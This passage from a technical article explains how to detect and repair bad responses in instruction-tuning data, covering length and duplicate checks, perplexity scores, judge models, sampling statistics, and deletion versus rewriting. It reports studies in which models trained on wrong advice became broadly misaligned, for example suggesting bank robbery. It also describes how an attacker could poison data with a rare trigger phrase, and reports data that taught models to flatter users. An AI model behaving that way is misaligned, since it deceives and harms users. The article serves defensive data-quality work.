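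Whether a refusal is bad therefore depends on the request it follows. A sign of danger in the request gives the model a cue for refusing that ordinary requests lack. Deleting every response that starts with an apology would remove the good refusals along with the bad, including the examples that teach the model which requests to refuse.

### Bad advice that spreads beyond its subject

False responses can also cause emergent misalignment, in which bad behaviour spreads beyond the subject of the training data. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025, when they trained GPT-4o to write insecure code and the model began giving malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming.

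Wang and colleagues showed that ordinary bad advice can also make a model broadly misaligned. They used GPT-4o to generate 6,000 requests in each of eight fields, including health, law, car maintenance and maths, and to write a correct, an obviously wrong and a subtly wrong response to each. They then trained copies of GPT-4o on one field and one kind of response at a time. Wrong responses caused broad misalignment in every field, while correct ones didn't. For example, a model trained on wrong car advice suggested robbing a bank when asked how to make money quickly. Subtle errors did slightly more harm than obvious ones.

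Training on maths answers that GPT-4o wrote to be wrong made a model behave less decently, whereas the failed attempts at maths problems in the reasoning demonstrations made a model better at maths. Wang and colleagues suggest that consistently bad advice fits the persona of a malicious or sarcastic adviser. A failed attempt would fit an honest but fallible problem-solver just as well. This explanation is plausible, but neither study compared the two kinds of error directly, with the same model and the same tests of conduct.

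Wang and colleagues varied the share of wrong responses in a dataset fixed at 6,000 examples. With subtly wrong health advice, misalignment appeared when 25% of the responses were wrong. With insecure code, it appeared at 75%, although the researchers attributed the weaker effect to how they had generated the code data. They also used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into separate features, and found a feature that was most active on the speech of toxic characters. This feature became noticeably more active when only 5% of the responses were bad, which gave a warning while the model's answers still looked normal.

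*How Much of Your Data Can Suck?* tested a similar range of rates, but its claim of a sharp fall at 10% wrong data, mentioned earlier, deserves little weight. The claim appears in the paper's conclusion and contradicts its results section, which describes the effects of 10% to 25% wrong data as insignificant. The detailed results fit the milder description. In finance, health and law, performance recovered steeply once a quarter of the data was correct, and moral conduct suffered noticeably only when more than three-quarters was wrong. The "100% correct" point on the paper's graphs is GPT-4o without any extra training, so part of the loss at 10% could come from the training itself.

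The number of bad examples matters as well as their share. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) trained the 7-billion-parameter model OLMo 3 on only 5,900 pieces of wrong career advice, after which about 45% of its test answers were misaligned. A random 5% of that data (295 examples) was enough to produce a slightly higher rate, but a random 1% (59 examples) was not. In the OpenAI experiment, 300 bad responses among 5,700 good ones had no visible effect on the model's answers. The models, subjects and judges differ, but the comparison suggests that good responses can reduce the effect of bad ones.

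Bad responses also differ in how much harm they do. Paulo and colleagues found that removing a random fifth of the career advice had almost no effect. Removing the fifth they estimated to be most influential lowered the misalignment rate to about 40%, while removing the least influential fifth raised it to almost 55%. Neither an example's length nor the model's loss on it predicted its influence well. The harm seems to come more from what the responses advise than from how they phrase it. Epifano (2026), in *Correct, Don't Delete*, paraphrased a quarter of the bad medical advice in a mixed dataset without changing its meaning, and saw no clear benefit. Context can matter too. Betley and colleagues found that misalignment did not spread when the request said the insecure code was for teaching purposes, an early form of inoculation prompt.

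None of these rates is a safe limit for data from people who might want to corrupt a model, even if it is tolerable for accidental errors. Wang and colleagues point out that in earlier research, poisoning much less than 25% of the data changed models' behaviour. Unlike a careless contributor, an attacker can deliberately choose examples for their effect, make them all alike and tie the bad behaviour to a rare phrase, so that the model behaves normally on every test that doesn't contain the phrase.

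## Finding bad responses in a dataset

No single check finds every kind of bad response. A token count can identify a short response but not an answer to the wrong request, and usually only a reader who knows the subject will catch a fluent falsehood. Developers therefore tend to start with checks that cost almost nothing to run, then use judge models and human readers to find what those miss. *NebulaExp-8B* (2026), a report by the Chinese company ZTE on tuning a fairly small model, describes a pipeline of this type for 3.84 million examples from public datasets. The pipeline combined simple rules, model scores and correctness checks. Its response filters removed wrong final answers, heavy repetition, muddled languages or styles, unfinished reasoning, incomplete text, and responses that ignored the instructions.

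### Lengths, duplicates and endings

The first step is to plot a histogram of response lengths for each type of request. A single histogram for the whole dataset would mix answers that should differ in length. Necula, Gvadzabia and Serrano, in *"High-Quality" Data for Early-Stage Instruction Tuning*, give an example from FLAN, a large collection of language tasks. It includes a request to write a positive Yelp review and a request to say whether a given review is positive. The single word "Positive" is a complete answer only to the second.

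A logarithmic scale helps when plotting response lengths, because they can range from one token to several thousand. A second peak at the short end suggests a batch of clipped answers. A narrow spike at one exact length usually means that a teacher model hit its output limit. Plotting each contributor separately also helps, since one person's hurried work can be hidden in the combined plot. In the 2024 contamination experiment, clean responses averaged about 1,600 characters and the printed short example had 630, so 400 responses like it would probably have stood out.

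Deleting every response below a fixed length is riskier than plotting the lengths, because it can also remove good responses. The AI company Reflection found a similar problem with web text. According to its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a standard set of simple filters would have removed 80% to 88% of the text in its curated science, code and maths collections.

The next step is to search for duplicates. An identical response under several different requests is often boilerplate, or a sign that someone pasted the same text to save time. To find near-duplicates among its training tasks, Reflection broke each text into overlapping runs of seven characters and compared the resulting sets $A$ and $B$:

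$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

It used a strict threshold, treating two training samples as duplicates when $J$ reached 0.95. Replacing one five-letter word in a 1,000-character response changes about 11 of its 994 runs, which lowers $J$ to 0.98. Three such replacements lower it to 0.94, below the threshold. A developer looking for lightly reworded boilerplate needs a lower threshold, and then has to read some of the matches, because good answers to similar requests also overlap.

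A short script can find most broken endings, such as missing final punctuation, an unclosed bracket or an unfinished code block. Repetition is almost as easy to find. According to *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026), the filter for OLMo, a family of open models, ignores any chunk of text that contains 32 or more consecutive copies of the same sequence of up to 13 tokens. This rule is for general text training, and a response that repeated one sentence ten times would pass it. Compressing each response is a more flexible test, because repetitive text shrinks far more than ordinary prose.

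A quick way to find stock refusals is to count how often each five-word opening appears in the responses. The most common openings will include repeated refusals such as "I'm sorry, but I can't", along with patterns nobody thought to search for, such as a teacher model beginning half its answers the same way. Someone then has to read the refused requests, since a refusal may be the right response.

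### Four scores and what they miss

Scores from a model can find faults that leave no mark on length or punctuation. Let $x$ be the request and $y$ the response, with $T$ tokens. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token:

$$\text{PPL}(y \mid x) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})\right)$$

A perplexity of 10 means the model's predictions were, on average, about as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely tokens. In the table, $f$ is an embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers so that texts on similar subjects get similar lists. The last two columns follow from the formulas and are not test results.

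| Score | Formula | Should catch | Likely mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response ratio | Response tokens ÷ request tokens | Clipped answers to brief, open questions | Misses long junk; flags good summaries and one-word labels |
| Perplexity | $\text{PPL}(y \mid x)$ | Garbled text, the wrong language | Misses fluent junk and falsehoods; flags unusual good writing |
| Similarity | $\cos(f(x), f(y))$ | Answers to some other request | Misses anything bad but on topic; flags good code and one-word answers |
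| Instruction-following difficulty | $\text{PPL}(y \mid x) \div \text{PPL}(y)$ | Irrelevant or generic answers | Misses on-topic junk and falsehoods; flags original answers |

Similarity scores are especially good for finding responses that a script shifted by one row, because the low scores form an unbroken run. Both ends of a perplexity ranking are worth reading. Garbled text ranks high, while stock phrases and loops rank low because a model predicts them easily.

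Instruction-following difficulty measures how much the request helps to predict the response. Suppose the response to "Why is my sourdough loaf so dense?" is "It rose too little", that each word is one token, and that the model gives these probabilities:

| Token | With the request | Without the request |
|---|---|---|
| It | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| rose | 0.5 | 0.02 |
| too | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| little | 0.5 | 0.1 |
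| **Average loss** | **0.80** | **2.30** |
| **Perplexity** | **2.24** | **10** |

The difficulty score is 2.24 ÷ 10, or 0.22. If the response had been a remark about San Francisco's history, the question about bread would have barely helped predict it, and the score would have been close to 1. A score above 1 means the request made the response harder to predict, which is a good reason to read the example.

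*What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (Han and Huang, 2026) gives this version of the formula. Other versions divide the average losses instead, which gives 0.80 ÷ 2.30, or 0.35. Both ratios fall below 1 in the same cases, but they can rank examples differently. A response with average losses of 1.2 and 2.0 scores 0.60 by loss and 0.45 by perplexity, while one with losses of 0.5 and 1.0 scores 0.50 by loss and 0.61 by perplexity. Anyone who borrows a threshold from a paper should check which ratio it used.

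Methods for selecting good examples can also select bad ones. They often keep examples with high difficulty scores, where the request does little to help the model predict the response, because the model has more to learn from them. But the request also does little to help the model predict a mismatched response, so a developer who simply keeps the highest-scoring examples could end up with a larger share of bad responses.

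Simple scores such as length and perplexity can be unreliable for choosing training examples. *Improving Data Efficiency via Curating LLM-Driven Rating Systems* (Pang, Wei and colleagues, 2024) compared several ways of picking 10,000 examples from a pool of 300,000. Picking by length or by perplexity led to lower average test results than picking at random. For length, one multilingual test accounts for the whole shortfall. Of the other four tests, picking the longest examples gave slightly better results than picking at random on three and slightly worse on one.

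### Which score predicts usefulness?

Necula's team made the most systematic recent comparison of simple scores. They tested response ratio, similarity, total length and "semantic density", which is higher when a response uses rarer words. For each score, they sorted the examples, split them into three bins with about the same number of tokens, and trained a model on each bin. They did this with two base models and two datasets (FLAN and Natural Instructions), for a total of 48 training runs.

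Response ratio was the most reliable predictor. The bin with the highest ratios gave low perplexity on held-out examples in every setting. Similarity worked well on Natural Instructions but not on FLAN, where the middle bin did best. The researchers traced this to an overlap between the two measures, as 49% of FLAN's high-ratio examples were also in the middle similarity bin. When they removed the high-ratio examples and sorted the rest by similarity again, the middle bin lost its advantage. Removing the high-similarity examples barely changed the results for response ratio.

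The evidence from the models' answers is weaker. Claude Sonnet 5 scored answers to 100 held-out requests from 1 to 10, and the confidence intervals for the three bins overlapped heavily. Necula and colleagues also note that they used a single random seed, a tenth of each training set and models of roughly one size. They warn that a filter based on response ratio may undervalue short answers that are correct and useful, and advise against using any single score as a universal filter.

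The bigger limitation for finding bad responses is that the study mostly compared sentences with single words, and mostly across different tasks, rather than full answers with careless ones to the same request. In Natural Instructions, the median answer was nine tokens long in the high-ratio bin and one token long in the others. In FLAN, the medians were 24.5 and 3. The high-ratio bins also gave the model more to learn from. Judging by the medians, responses made up roughly 6% of the text in Natural Instructions' high-ratio bin and 0.6% in the others. A dataset builder can reasonably conclude that long requests with tiny answers are an inefficient use of training, but a low ratio is not evidence that an answer is bad.

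### Testing an example on its neighbours

Han and Huang score an example by its effect on other examples. Through in-context learning, a language model can pick up a task from a demonstration in its prompt without any training. Showing the model a good response should therefore make good responses to related requests easier to predict.

For each candidate $a$, the method finds examples with similar requests, sorts them into clusters, and takes the most complex request from each cluster as a probe. It then measures how much the candidate lowers the difficulty of each probe $b$:

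$$\text{influence}(a \to b) = \text{IFD}(b) - \text{IFD}(b \mid a)$$

A negative value means the demonstration made the probe harder. The final score averages these effects, giving more weight to probes less similar to the candidate so that near-copies of it have little effect on the score.

An example's difficulty was a poor guide to its influence. In a version of Alpaca with answers by GPT-4, the hardest tenth of examples and the most influential tenth overlapped by 10.1%, about what two random tenths would share. In the WizardLM dataset, the overlap was 14.4%. Across all examples, the rank correlations between difficulty and influence were 0.39 for Alpaca and 0.26 for WizardLM. These are weak but positive, although the paper's abstract describes the relationship as negative.

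In *Importance-Aware Data Selection for Efficient LLM Instruction Tuning*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2025) use a related score that measures the effect in the other direction. They show the model the example in the dataset most similar to the candidate, then subtract the candidate's ordinary loss from its loss with that demonstration. They keep the candidates with the highest scores, on the theory that these expose the model's weaknesses. But a good neighbour will not help the model predict an irrelevant or garbled response either, so this score could favour some bad data. Han and Huang's score seems safer for finding bad responses, because a junk response is unlikely to make its neighbours' good answers more predictable.

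Neither paper tested its score by planting known bad responses in the data. That test is easy to run, and other researchers have run versions of it. *First is Not Really Better Than Last* (2025) uses a "noise detection rate", the share of mislabelled examples that a score places among the least useful few percent. *For-Value* (2025) reports that most existing scores failed to separate clean examples from noisy ones in a medical dataset, though its own method did better. A developer can add 100 short, junk and swapped responses to a copy of the data and count how many land in the worst tenth, where a score no better than chance would put about ten.

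### Grading by a judge model

A judge model can read the whole response and detect that it is vague or ignores half the request. This takes more compute than the scores above, and the result depends heavily on the instructions. A request to "rate this from 1 to 10" gives the judge no standard for those marks. The rubric that Necula's team wrote for their trained models' answers is a good starting point. It describes each band of marks (3 or 4 means major errors with only a small useful portion, for example). It also includes instructions to give no credit for length or polish that the task doesn't need, to write a brief explanation before the mark, and to treat the text as quoted material and ignore any instructions inside it.

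Programs are better than model judges for responses that can be checked directly. ZTE's team ran code against test cases and used 54 small programs to check whether responses followed instructions about keywords, length and format. Qwen3-235B judged the responses with no checkable answer, but it was also one of the two models that had rewritten the dataset's responses in a uniform style. A model may overlook errors in responses it wrote itself, so it makes sense to use a judge from another company.

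Pang and colleagues studied the mistakes language models make when grading examples. Three models graded 300,000 examples from 0 to 5. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B gave a large share of them a 3, while GPT-4o-mini spread its grades more widely, and its errors were mostly off by one grade. Some errors were serious. One request asked where a bullet had hit Donald Trump in 2024, and the response said he had not been shot. The judge gave this response a 5, while a person gave it a 1. The judge's knowledge may have predated the event.

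Their correction needs no human grades. It represents the judge's errors as a table of probabilities, where $T_{ij}$ is the chance that an example with true grade $i$ receives grade $j$. To estimate the table, the method finds each example's two nearest neighbours in an embedding space and assumes that all three deserve the same grade. Any disagreement among them is then the judge's error, and the frequencies of the different disagreements are enough to solve for $T$ and for the share $p_i$ of examples that truly deserve each grade. If $N_i$ examples received grade $i$, and $q_i$ is that number as a share of the dataset, the estimated number of wrong grades among them is

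$$N_i\left(1 - \frac{T_{ii}\,p_i}{q_i}\right)$$

Suppose the judge gave a 5 to 10,000 of 50,000 examples, so $q_5 = 0.2$. If 15% of examples truly deserve a 5 and the judge gives a 5 to 80% of those, then 1 − (0.8 × 0.15 ÷ 0.2) = 40% of the 5s are wrong. The method takes the 4,000 examples whose 5s fit their neighbours worst and replaces those grades with ones that fit better. A further step limits the number of changes, because otherwise the many 3s would lower the grades of good examples.

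This correction modestly improved the models trained on the selected data, with all three judges. But it could wrongly raise the grades of isolated bad responses. If a judge correctly gives a sloppy answer a 1 and its neighbours are good answers with 4s, the method may raise the 1 to a 4. Pang and colleagues acknowledge that small differences in wording can make a correct answer wrong without moving it far in the embedding space. They expect averaging over many neighbourhoods to limit the damage, but this helps with the estimate of $T$, not with the individual response. It is probably safest to let the correction lower grades automatically and have a person review any that it would raise.

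A judge also needs checking against human grades. Reflection compared its judge of web pages with a small set of human-labelled pages, many chosen to be tricky. The judge reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.82, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Two widely used quality classifiers did poorly on the same pages, and one was barely better than guessing, so a popular filter may not suit a new dataset.

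### Clues from a trial run

Some faults become obvious only after a model has trained on the data. *No Second Run* (2026) describes developers who noticed that their pilot models were producing adverts, and traced these to adverts left in the training text. Reading a trial model's answers can reveal problems in the same way, and a trial run on one or two thousand examples takes little compute.

Sudden jumps in the training loss, called spikes, can also help locate bad data. Reflection's team looked for spikes during small trial runs of Beam's "midtraining", a stage between general text training and instruction tuning. They made the runs exactly repeatable so that they could tell which batch of data the model was processing when a spike occurred. In those batches they found corrupted content, malformed formatting, excessive repetition and preprocessing errors, and they wrote filters for each.

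A loss spike doesn't prove that the batch is bad. Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes*, found that skipping the batches that triggered brief spikes and restoring the optimiser's earlier state only postponed the next spike. The cause lay partly in the model's parameters or the optimiser, which sets the size and direction of each update. They provoked the spikes with unusually high learning rates in general text training, so such cases may be less common in instruction tuning. Fluent junk responses are also unlikely to cause a spike, because they are easy to predict. Instruction-tuning datasets are small enough to record the loss for every example, which is more informative than waiting for a whole batch's loss to spike.

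*Predictive Data Debugging*, which the interpretability company Goodfire published on its own site in June 2026, aims to find such problems before training. It works on preference data, in which each request has a preferred and a rejected response. The researchers run both responses through a model, use a sparse autoencoder to list the concepts active in each, and test which concepts separate the preferred responses from the rejected ones. They report that these differences predicted what the model learned with an $R^2$ of 0.9, where 1 is a perfect prediction. In one open dataset of 260,000 pairs, they found examples that taught the model to invent links and to flatter people who asked nonsensical physics questions.

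In *Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026), Goodfire tested the method on a planted fault. The researchers rewrote the responses to 5% of the requests in an instruction-tuning dataset to show an odd trait, such as mentioning goblins. For the next training stage, they made new preference pairs that rewarded the trait for 5% of the requests. The trained model mentioned goblins in about half its responses, and the method identified the cause.

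An instruction-tuning dataset has no rejected responses to compare with, and Goodfire lists instruction tuning among its future plans. A developer could try comparing the dataset's responses with trusted answers to the same requests, but nobody seems to have tested whether this finds careless responses.

### Reading a random sample

However good the automatic checks are, someone should read a random sample of what remains. The sample has to be random because responses picked by a score can reveal only the faults which that score detects. If a share $p$ of the responses is bad, the chance that a sample of $n$ contains none is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% for a sample of 300 gives

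$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 0.01$$

If a reader finds no bad responses among 300, the contamination rate is below about 1% (roughly 3 divided by the sample size) with 95% confidence. If the reader finds six, the best estimate is 2%, with a 95% interval from about 0.7% to 4.3%.

These figures hold only if the reader recognises every bad response. If they notice only 80%, finding none in a sample of 300 puts the limit at about 1.2%, and they may always miss confident errors in subjects they don't know well. The limit also applies only to the dataset as a whole. If the 300 responses come equally from ten contributors, finding nothing wrong with one contributor's 30 leaves a limit of 9.5% for that person.

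Reading also shows how well a filter works. Two numbers matter: its recall $r$, the share of bad responses it catches, and its false-alarm rate $f$, the share of good responses it wrongly drops. If the contamination rate was $c$, the rate after filtering is

$$c' = \frac{c(1-r)}{c(1-r) + (1-c)(1-f)}$$

In a dataset of 2,000 examples with 400 bad ones, as in the 2024 experiment, a filter that catches 90% of bad responses and wrongly drops 5% of good ones would remove 360 bad responses and 80 good ones. That would leave 40 bad and 1,520 good, reducing the share of bad responses from 20% to about 2.6%. A second filter with the same error rates would reduce it to about 0.3% if the two filters' mistakes were unrelated. Their mistakes are usually related, because a bad response subtle enough to get past one filter is more likely than average to get past another.

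Recall is hard to measure when bad responses are rare. Suppose a filter flags 500 of 10,000 responses. A reader checks 100 of the flagged responses and finds 70 bad ones, which suggests that 350 of the 500 are bad. The reader also checks 300 of the 9,500 that passed and finds three bad ones, which suggests that the filter missed 95. Estimated recall is therefore 350 out of 445, or 79%. Because the second sample contained only three bad responses, sampling error alone means the true recall could be anywhere from about 56% to 95%.

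Reflection had this problem with a filter for runaway repetition in scanned documents. It checked more pages from the types and score ranges where repetition was likely, then weighted each page by one divided by its chance of selection so that the results still represented the whole collection. By this measure, the filter caught 92% of repetitive pages and wrongly flagged only 0.06% of clean ones.

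A low false-alarm rate matters most when the data is already fairly clean. If only 20 of 2,000 responses are bad, a filter with 90% recall and a 5% false-alarm rate removes 18 of them along with 99 good responses.

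## Deleting bad responses or rewriting them

A developer who finds bad responses can delete those examples, or keep the requests and rewrite the responses. Deletion takes little effort and adds no new errors, but it removes the requests too. Rewriting preserves them, but the quality of the new responses depends on whoever writes them. In most studies that tried both on the same data, rewriting produced a better model, by margins that ranged from large to barely detectable. Deletion has worked best where the bad examples came from one identifiable source.

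### Early evidence for deletion

The case for deletion dates from 2023, when LIMA compared a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 2,000 Stack Exchange answers filtered for quality and style with another trained on 2,000 unfiltered ones. ChatGPT graded the models' answers on a six-point scale, and the model trained on filtered data scored about half a point higher. The two sets contained different questions, so the filter may have improved the questions as well as the answers.

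AlpaGasus, from the same year, used GPT-3.5-Turbo to grade all 52,000 Alpaca responses out of 5 and kept the roughly 9,000 that scored at least 4.5. In its tests, the model trained on this smaller dataset did better than the one trained on all of Alpaca. *CoachLM* (Liu, Tao and colleagues, 2023) compared the two models again on four sets of requests and found an average advantage of only 1.5 percentage points. Each set had between 80 and 252 requests, so a gap of that size could easily be due to chance. There is therefore only weak evidence that discarding more than four-fifths of Alpaca helped much, though it evidently did little harm.

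The filter rejected a large share of the coding examples, and AlpaGasus was relatively weak at coding afterwards. If bad responses are more common for some kinds of request, any filter that removes them will reduce those requests' share of the data. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 requests concern code, and a filter rejects half of those responses but only a tenth of the others. The remaining 8,600 examples include 500 on code, so coding's share falls from 10% to 5.8%.

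In *Long Is More for Alignment*, Zhao and colleagues kept the 1,000 Alpaca examples with the longest responses, without using a judge. They reasoned that long responses contain more to learn and are harder to memorise. Llama-2-7B trained on these examples won 46.3% of comparisons with the same model trained on LIMA and lost 28.3%. It also won 71% of 425 human votes against a model trained on all of Alpaca, and the voters were told to ignore length.

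GPT-3.5-Turbo had graded most of those 1,000 long responses at 3.5, so AlpaGasus would have deleted them. The two filters disagreed about which examples were good, yet both seemed to improve on the full dataset, so it is doubtful that either succeeded mainly by removing bad responses.

### Testing the longest-response method

In the *Instruct-SkillMix* comparison described earlier, the model trained on the thousand longest Alpaca examples had a higher raw win rate than the one trained on a random thousand, but a lower win rate after controlling for length. It also scored higher on WildBench (−43.3 against −55.4), which Kaur and colleagues ran without a length adjustment. Much of the apparent benefit of the longest examples therefore came from teaching the model to write more.

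This tests only part of the method, because GPT-4-Turbo wrote new responses for both sets. The lengths of the original responses determined which requests were included, and a request that once drew a long response probably needs one. Length also cannot fully explain the win over LIMA, since the two models' answers were about equally long. But Moon and colleagues showed that which model wins that comparison depends on the training settings.

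Kaur and colleagues also trained Mistral-7B on several subsets of Alpaca with the older GPT-4 responses:

| Alpaca examples kept | Raw win rate | Length-controlled win rate | WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 52,002 | 7.5% | 8.6% | −80.5 |
| Random 5,200 | 8.7% | 11.1% | −74.4 |
| Longest 5,000 | 13.0% | 8.9% | −62.6 |
| Longest 1,000 | 12.8% | 10.1% | −63.4 |

Deleting nine-tenths of the dataset at random raised the length-controlled win rate by 2.5 points. Random deletion doesn't change the contamination rate, so something else must have caused the gain, likely that the researchers trained for three passes on the full dataset but for up to fifteen on the subsets. Researchers who compare a filtered subset with the whole dataset, but not with a random subset of the same size, can easily mistake this kind of gain for an effect of their filter.

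### Random selection from large pools

Most selection methods became known through tests that picked a few thousand examples from a pool of 200,000 or fewer. Xia, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Data Selection at Scale*, tried six of them on OpenHermes 2.5, which has a million examples from 16 sources, and on the English part of WildChat, which has 440,000 conversations between people and ChatGPT. Almost none clearly beat picking at random. Selecting for variety mattered more than selecting for quality, and selecting by length gave steady gains, especially for Llama-3-8B.

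In *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning*, Ivison, Zhang and colleagues (2025) selected training data from pools of up to 5.8 million examples. For each of seven tests, they chose 10,000 examples and trained Llama-2-7B on them. They then averaged the seven scores.

| How the 10,000 examples were chosen | From 200,000 | From 5.8 million |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 40.9 | 40.7 |
| At random, balanced across sources | 42.2 | 41.1 |
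| Highest perplexity | 34.2 | 30.4 |
| Middling perplexity | 39.4 | 38.9 |
| Highest instruction-following difficulty | 38.7 | 35.8 |
| Similarity to the test's example questions (RDS+) | 46.4 | 50.5 |

Selecting the examples with the highest perplexity did worst, and got worse as the pool grew. This would be expected if the highest-ranked examples are garbled text, because a larger pool contains more of it. Selecting by instruction-following difficulty had more mixed results. From the large pool, it scored 44.6 on AlpacaEval, against 15.1 for random selection, but on SQuAD, a reading test with very short answers, it scored 46.6 against 83.6. It seems to have picked examples that suit conversation but not other tasks.

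RDS+ was the exception to the poor results. It passes every example through the base model, averages the model's internal states with more weight on later tokens, and keeps the examples closest to a few sample questions from the target test. When Ivison and colleagues selected hundreds of thousands of examples or more, RDS+ beat random selection by about two points while using less total computing. The 2024 conclusion that random selection is nearly unbeatable was therefore too strong. But because RDS+ measures relevance to a known use, a sloppy answer to a relevant question could score well, so developers have no particular reason to think it removes bad responses.

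Neither study tested a judge model's grades on these pools. Xia and colleagues ruled them out as too expensive, though cost is less of an obstacle now. More importantly, picking the best 10,000 examples out of millions is a different task from removing the worst few percent. If nearly all of the pool is acceptable, nearly all of a random sample will be too, so selecting by quality score can improve little on it.

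### Deleting a bad subset

Deletion seems to work much better when the dataset contains a distinct group of harmful examples. In 2026 Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 pieces of risky financial advice, known to cause emergent misalignment, with 6,000 harmless conversations from UltraChat. They used several methods to choose 6,000 examples to delete, retrained the model, and counted misaligned answers.

| Method of choosing what to delete | Share of the bad advice deleted | Misaligned answers |
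|---|---|---|
| Nothing deleted | 0% | 18.7% |
| Random | 50% | 13.9% |
| Influence estimated from gradients (EK-FAC) | 71% | 12.2% |
| Shift in the model's internal activity | 68% | 6.1% |
| Probe (a simple classifier reading that activity) | 76% | 2.7% |
| Judge model | 97% | 0% |

The judge missed 163 bad examples, which made up 2.7% of the remaining data, yet none of the roughly 800 test answers was misaligned. An imperfect filter can therefore still be worth using. The gradient method removed slightly more bad advice than the activity method but left twice as much misalignment, so the number of examples deleted isn't all that matters. This fits the finding by Paulo and colleagues that some bad examples do far more damage than others.

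The test was easy for a judge because every bad example came from one dataset on one subject. Careless answers scattered among good ones on the same subjects would be harder to separate. When bad examples share a source, deleting the whole source can also work outside artificial mixtures. Goodfire's *probe based data attribution* traced a harmful behaviour that had arisen naturally in preference training to a few data sources. Leaving those sources out reduced the behaviour by 84%. For an instruction-tuning dataset, the equivalent would be dropping everything from one fraudulent contributor, including the responses that look fine.

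### CoachLM: learning from expert edits

In CoachLM, people did the first part of the rewriting. Liu, Tao and colleagues, at the Chinese company Huawei, had 17 language experts review 6,000 randomly chosen Alpaca examples. The experts set aside 1,088 as unsuitable, many because the request depended on something missing, such as a link to an article. They found faults in 46.8% of the rest and rewrote about 2,300 examples. The work took 129 person-days.

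The researchers then trained a revising model, based on the 6-billion-parameter ChatGLM2, to turn the original examples into the experts' versions. They used only the 30% of edits that changed the most text, because small edits made the reviser worse. They then used the reviser on the rest of Alpaca. The judge model PandaLM compared the resulting models' answers with reference answers, and a tie counted as half a win. All four models in the table started from the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA.

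| Training data | CoachLM requests (150) | PandaLM requests (170) | Vicuna requests (80) | Self-Instruct requests (252) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Alpaca | 48.0% | 62.6% | 38.8% | 53.8% |
| AlpaGasus, the best 9,000 | 49.7% | 65.9% | 38.1% | 55.6% |
| Alpaca with the experts' 2,300 rewrites | 52.0% | 65.3% | 42.5% | 55.0% |
| Alpaca revised throughout by CoachLM | 67.7% | 83.5% | 46.9% | 76.0% |

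Rewriting under 5% of the dataset by hand did at least as well as deleting over 80% of it, and automatically revising nearly all of it did far better than either. Some of the gain from automatic revision must come from length, since the average response grew from 44 words to 143. Human graders who didn't know which model wrote each response also preferred the model trained on the revised data, but by a smaller margin, 64.3 out of 100 against 58.6.

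After revision, the share of responses that ChatGPT graded above 4.5 rose from 17.7% to 78.9%. This is the best-known statistic about the revised data, but it makes the improvement look larger than it was. The average grade rose only from 3.95 to 4.31, which means that many responses were already just under 4.5.

CoachLM is good mainly at expanding responses, because that is what it learned from the experts' edits. About 44% of the response edits added explanation, background or further points of view, while under 7% corrected a factual or arithmetical mistake. One evaluator described a response containing an invented fact, which CoachLM kept and elaborated on. Another thought the revised answers gave too much detail for simple requests, such as adding two numbers.

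### Reflection-Tuning: criticise, then rewrite

*Reflection-Tuning* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2023) used ChatGPT to rewrite examples without human edits. For each example, ChatGPT first criticised the request on five points, including complexity, ambiguity and the knowledge required, and wrote a better request with a matching response. It then criticised that response for helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and detail, and wrote the final version. Criticising the text first gives the model specific faults to fix, whereas a bare instruction to improve it might produce only a paraphrase.

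On the first version of AlpacaEval, the model trained on the rewritten Alpaca data won 77.0% of comparisons, against 26.5% for the original Alpaca model. This is weak evidence that rewriting improved the quality of the responses, because the model's answers also grew from 396 characters to 1,397, and this version of the benchmark didn't control for length. The new model also started from Llama 2 rather than the first LLaMA. Scores on the knowledge test MMLU rose by about six points for both rewritten datasets in the study, probably more because of the newer base model than because of better responses.

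Zhao and colleagues used a one-step version, in which GPT-3.5-Turbo explained why a response wasn't good and then wrote a better one with the same content. They applied it to the 1,000 longest Alpaca responses. Across three base models, models trained on the rewritten responses beat LIMA-trained ones in 59.9% of comparisons and lost in 20.2%. Without the rewriting, training on the longest responses did not beat training on LIMA for the largest base model.

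### Back-and-forth translation: rewriting against filtering

The closest thing to a direct contest between the two repairs comes from Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Better Alignment with Instruction Back-and-Forth Translation*. Their raw material was ordinary web pages, which are often informative but rarely read like answers. The method has three steps:

1. A model trained on 3,200 OpenAssistant examples in reverse, from response to request, reads a web page and writes a request that the page could answer.
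2. A second model, trained on the same examples in the usual direction, grades how well the page answers the request. Only pairs with 5 out of 5 go forward.
3. Llama-2-70B-chat rewrites the page as a proper response, with both the page and the request in front of it.

By leaving out the second or third step, the researchers could measure what each contributed. The scores are raw win rates against text-davinci-003.

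| Steps applied to the web text | Llama-2-7B, 12,800 examples | Llama-2-70B, 51,200 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering only | 71.7% | 87.4% |
| Rewriting only | 73.4% | 90.5% |
| Filtering, then rewriting | 74.4% | 91.7% |

Rewriting beat deleting at both model sizes. The gap is less than one standard error for the smaller model and about two for the larger, treating the two results as independent. Combining the methods worked best at both sizes, though only slightly. It makes sense to delete pairs whose request and response are unrelated and rewrite the other bad responses.

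Nguyen and colleagues also tested whether the rewritten responses drew on the web pages or only on Llama-2-70B-chat's own knowledge. They had the model answer 25,600 of the same requests without seeing the pages. A model trained on those answers won 87.6% of comparisons, while one trained on the rewritten pages won 90.2%. On a measure of similarity between collections of text, where 1 means identical, the rewritten responses scored 0.34 against the unaided answers, while two samples of unaided answers scored 0.96 against each other, so the rewriting had kept a good deal from the pages.

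The teacher model should see the old response if it contains sound information in a poor form. If the response is false, the CoachLM example suggests that the teacher may build on the error, so it is safer to supply only the request, or the request with a trustworthy reference. Junk responses can also be left out, since they contain nothing worth keeping.

### How much depends on the teacher

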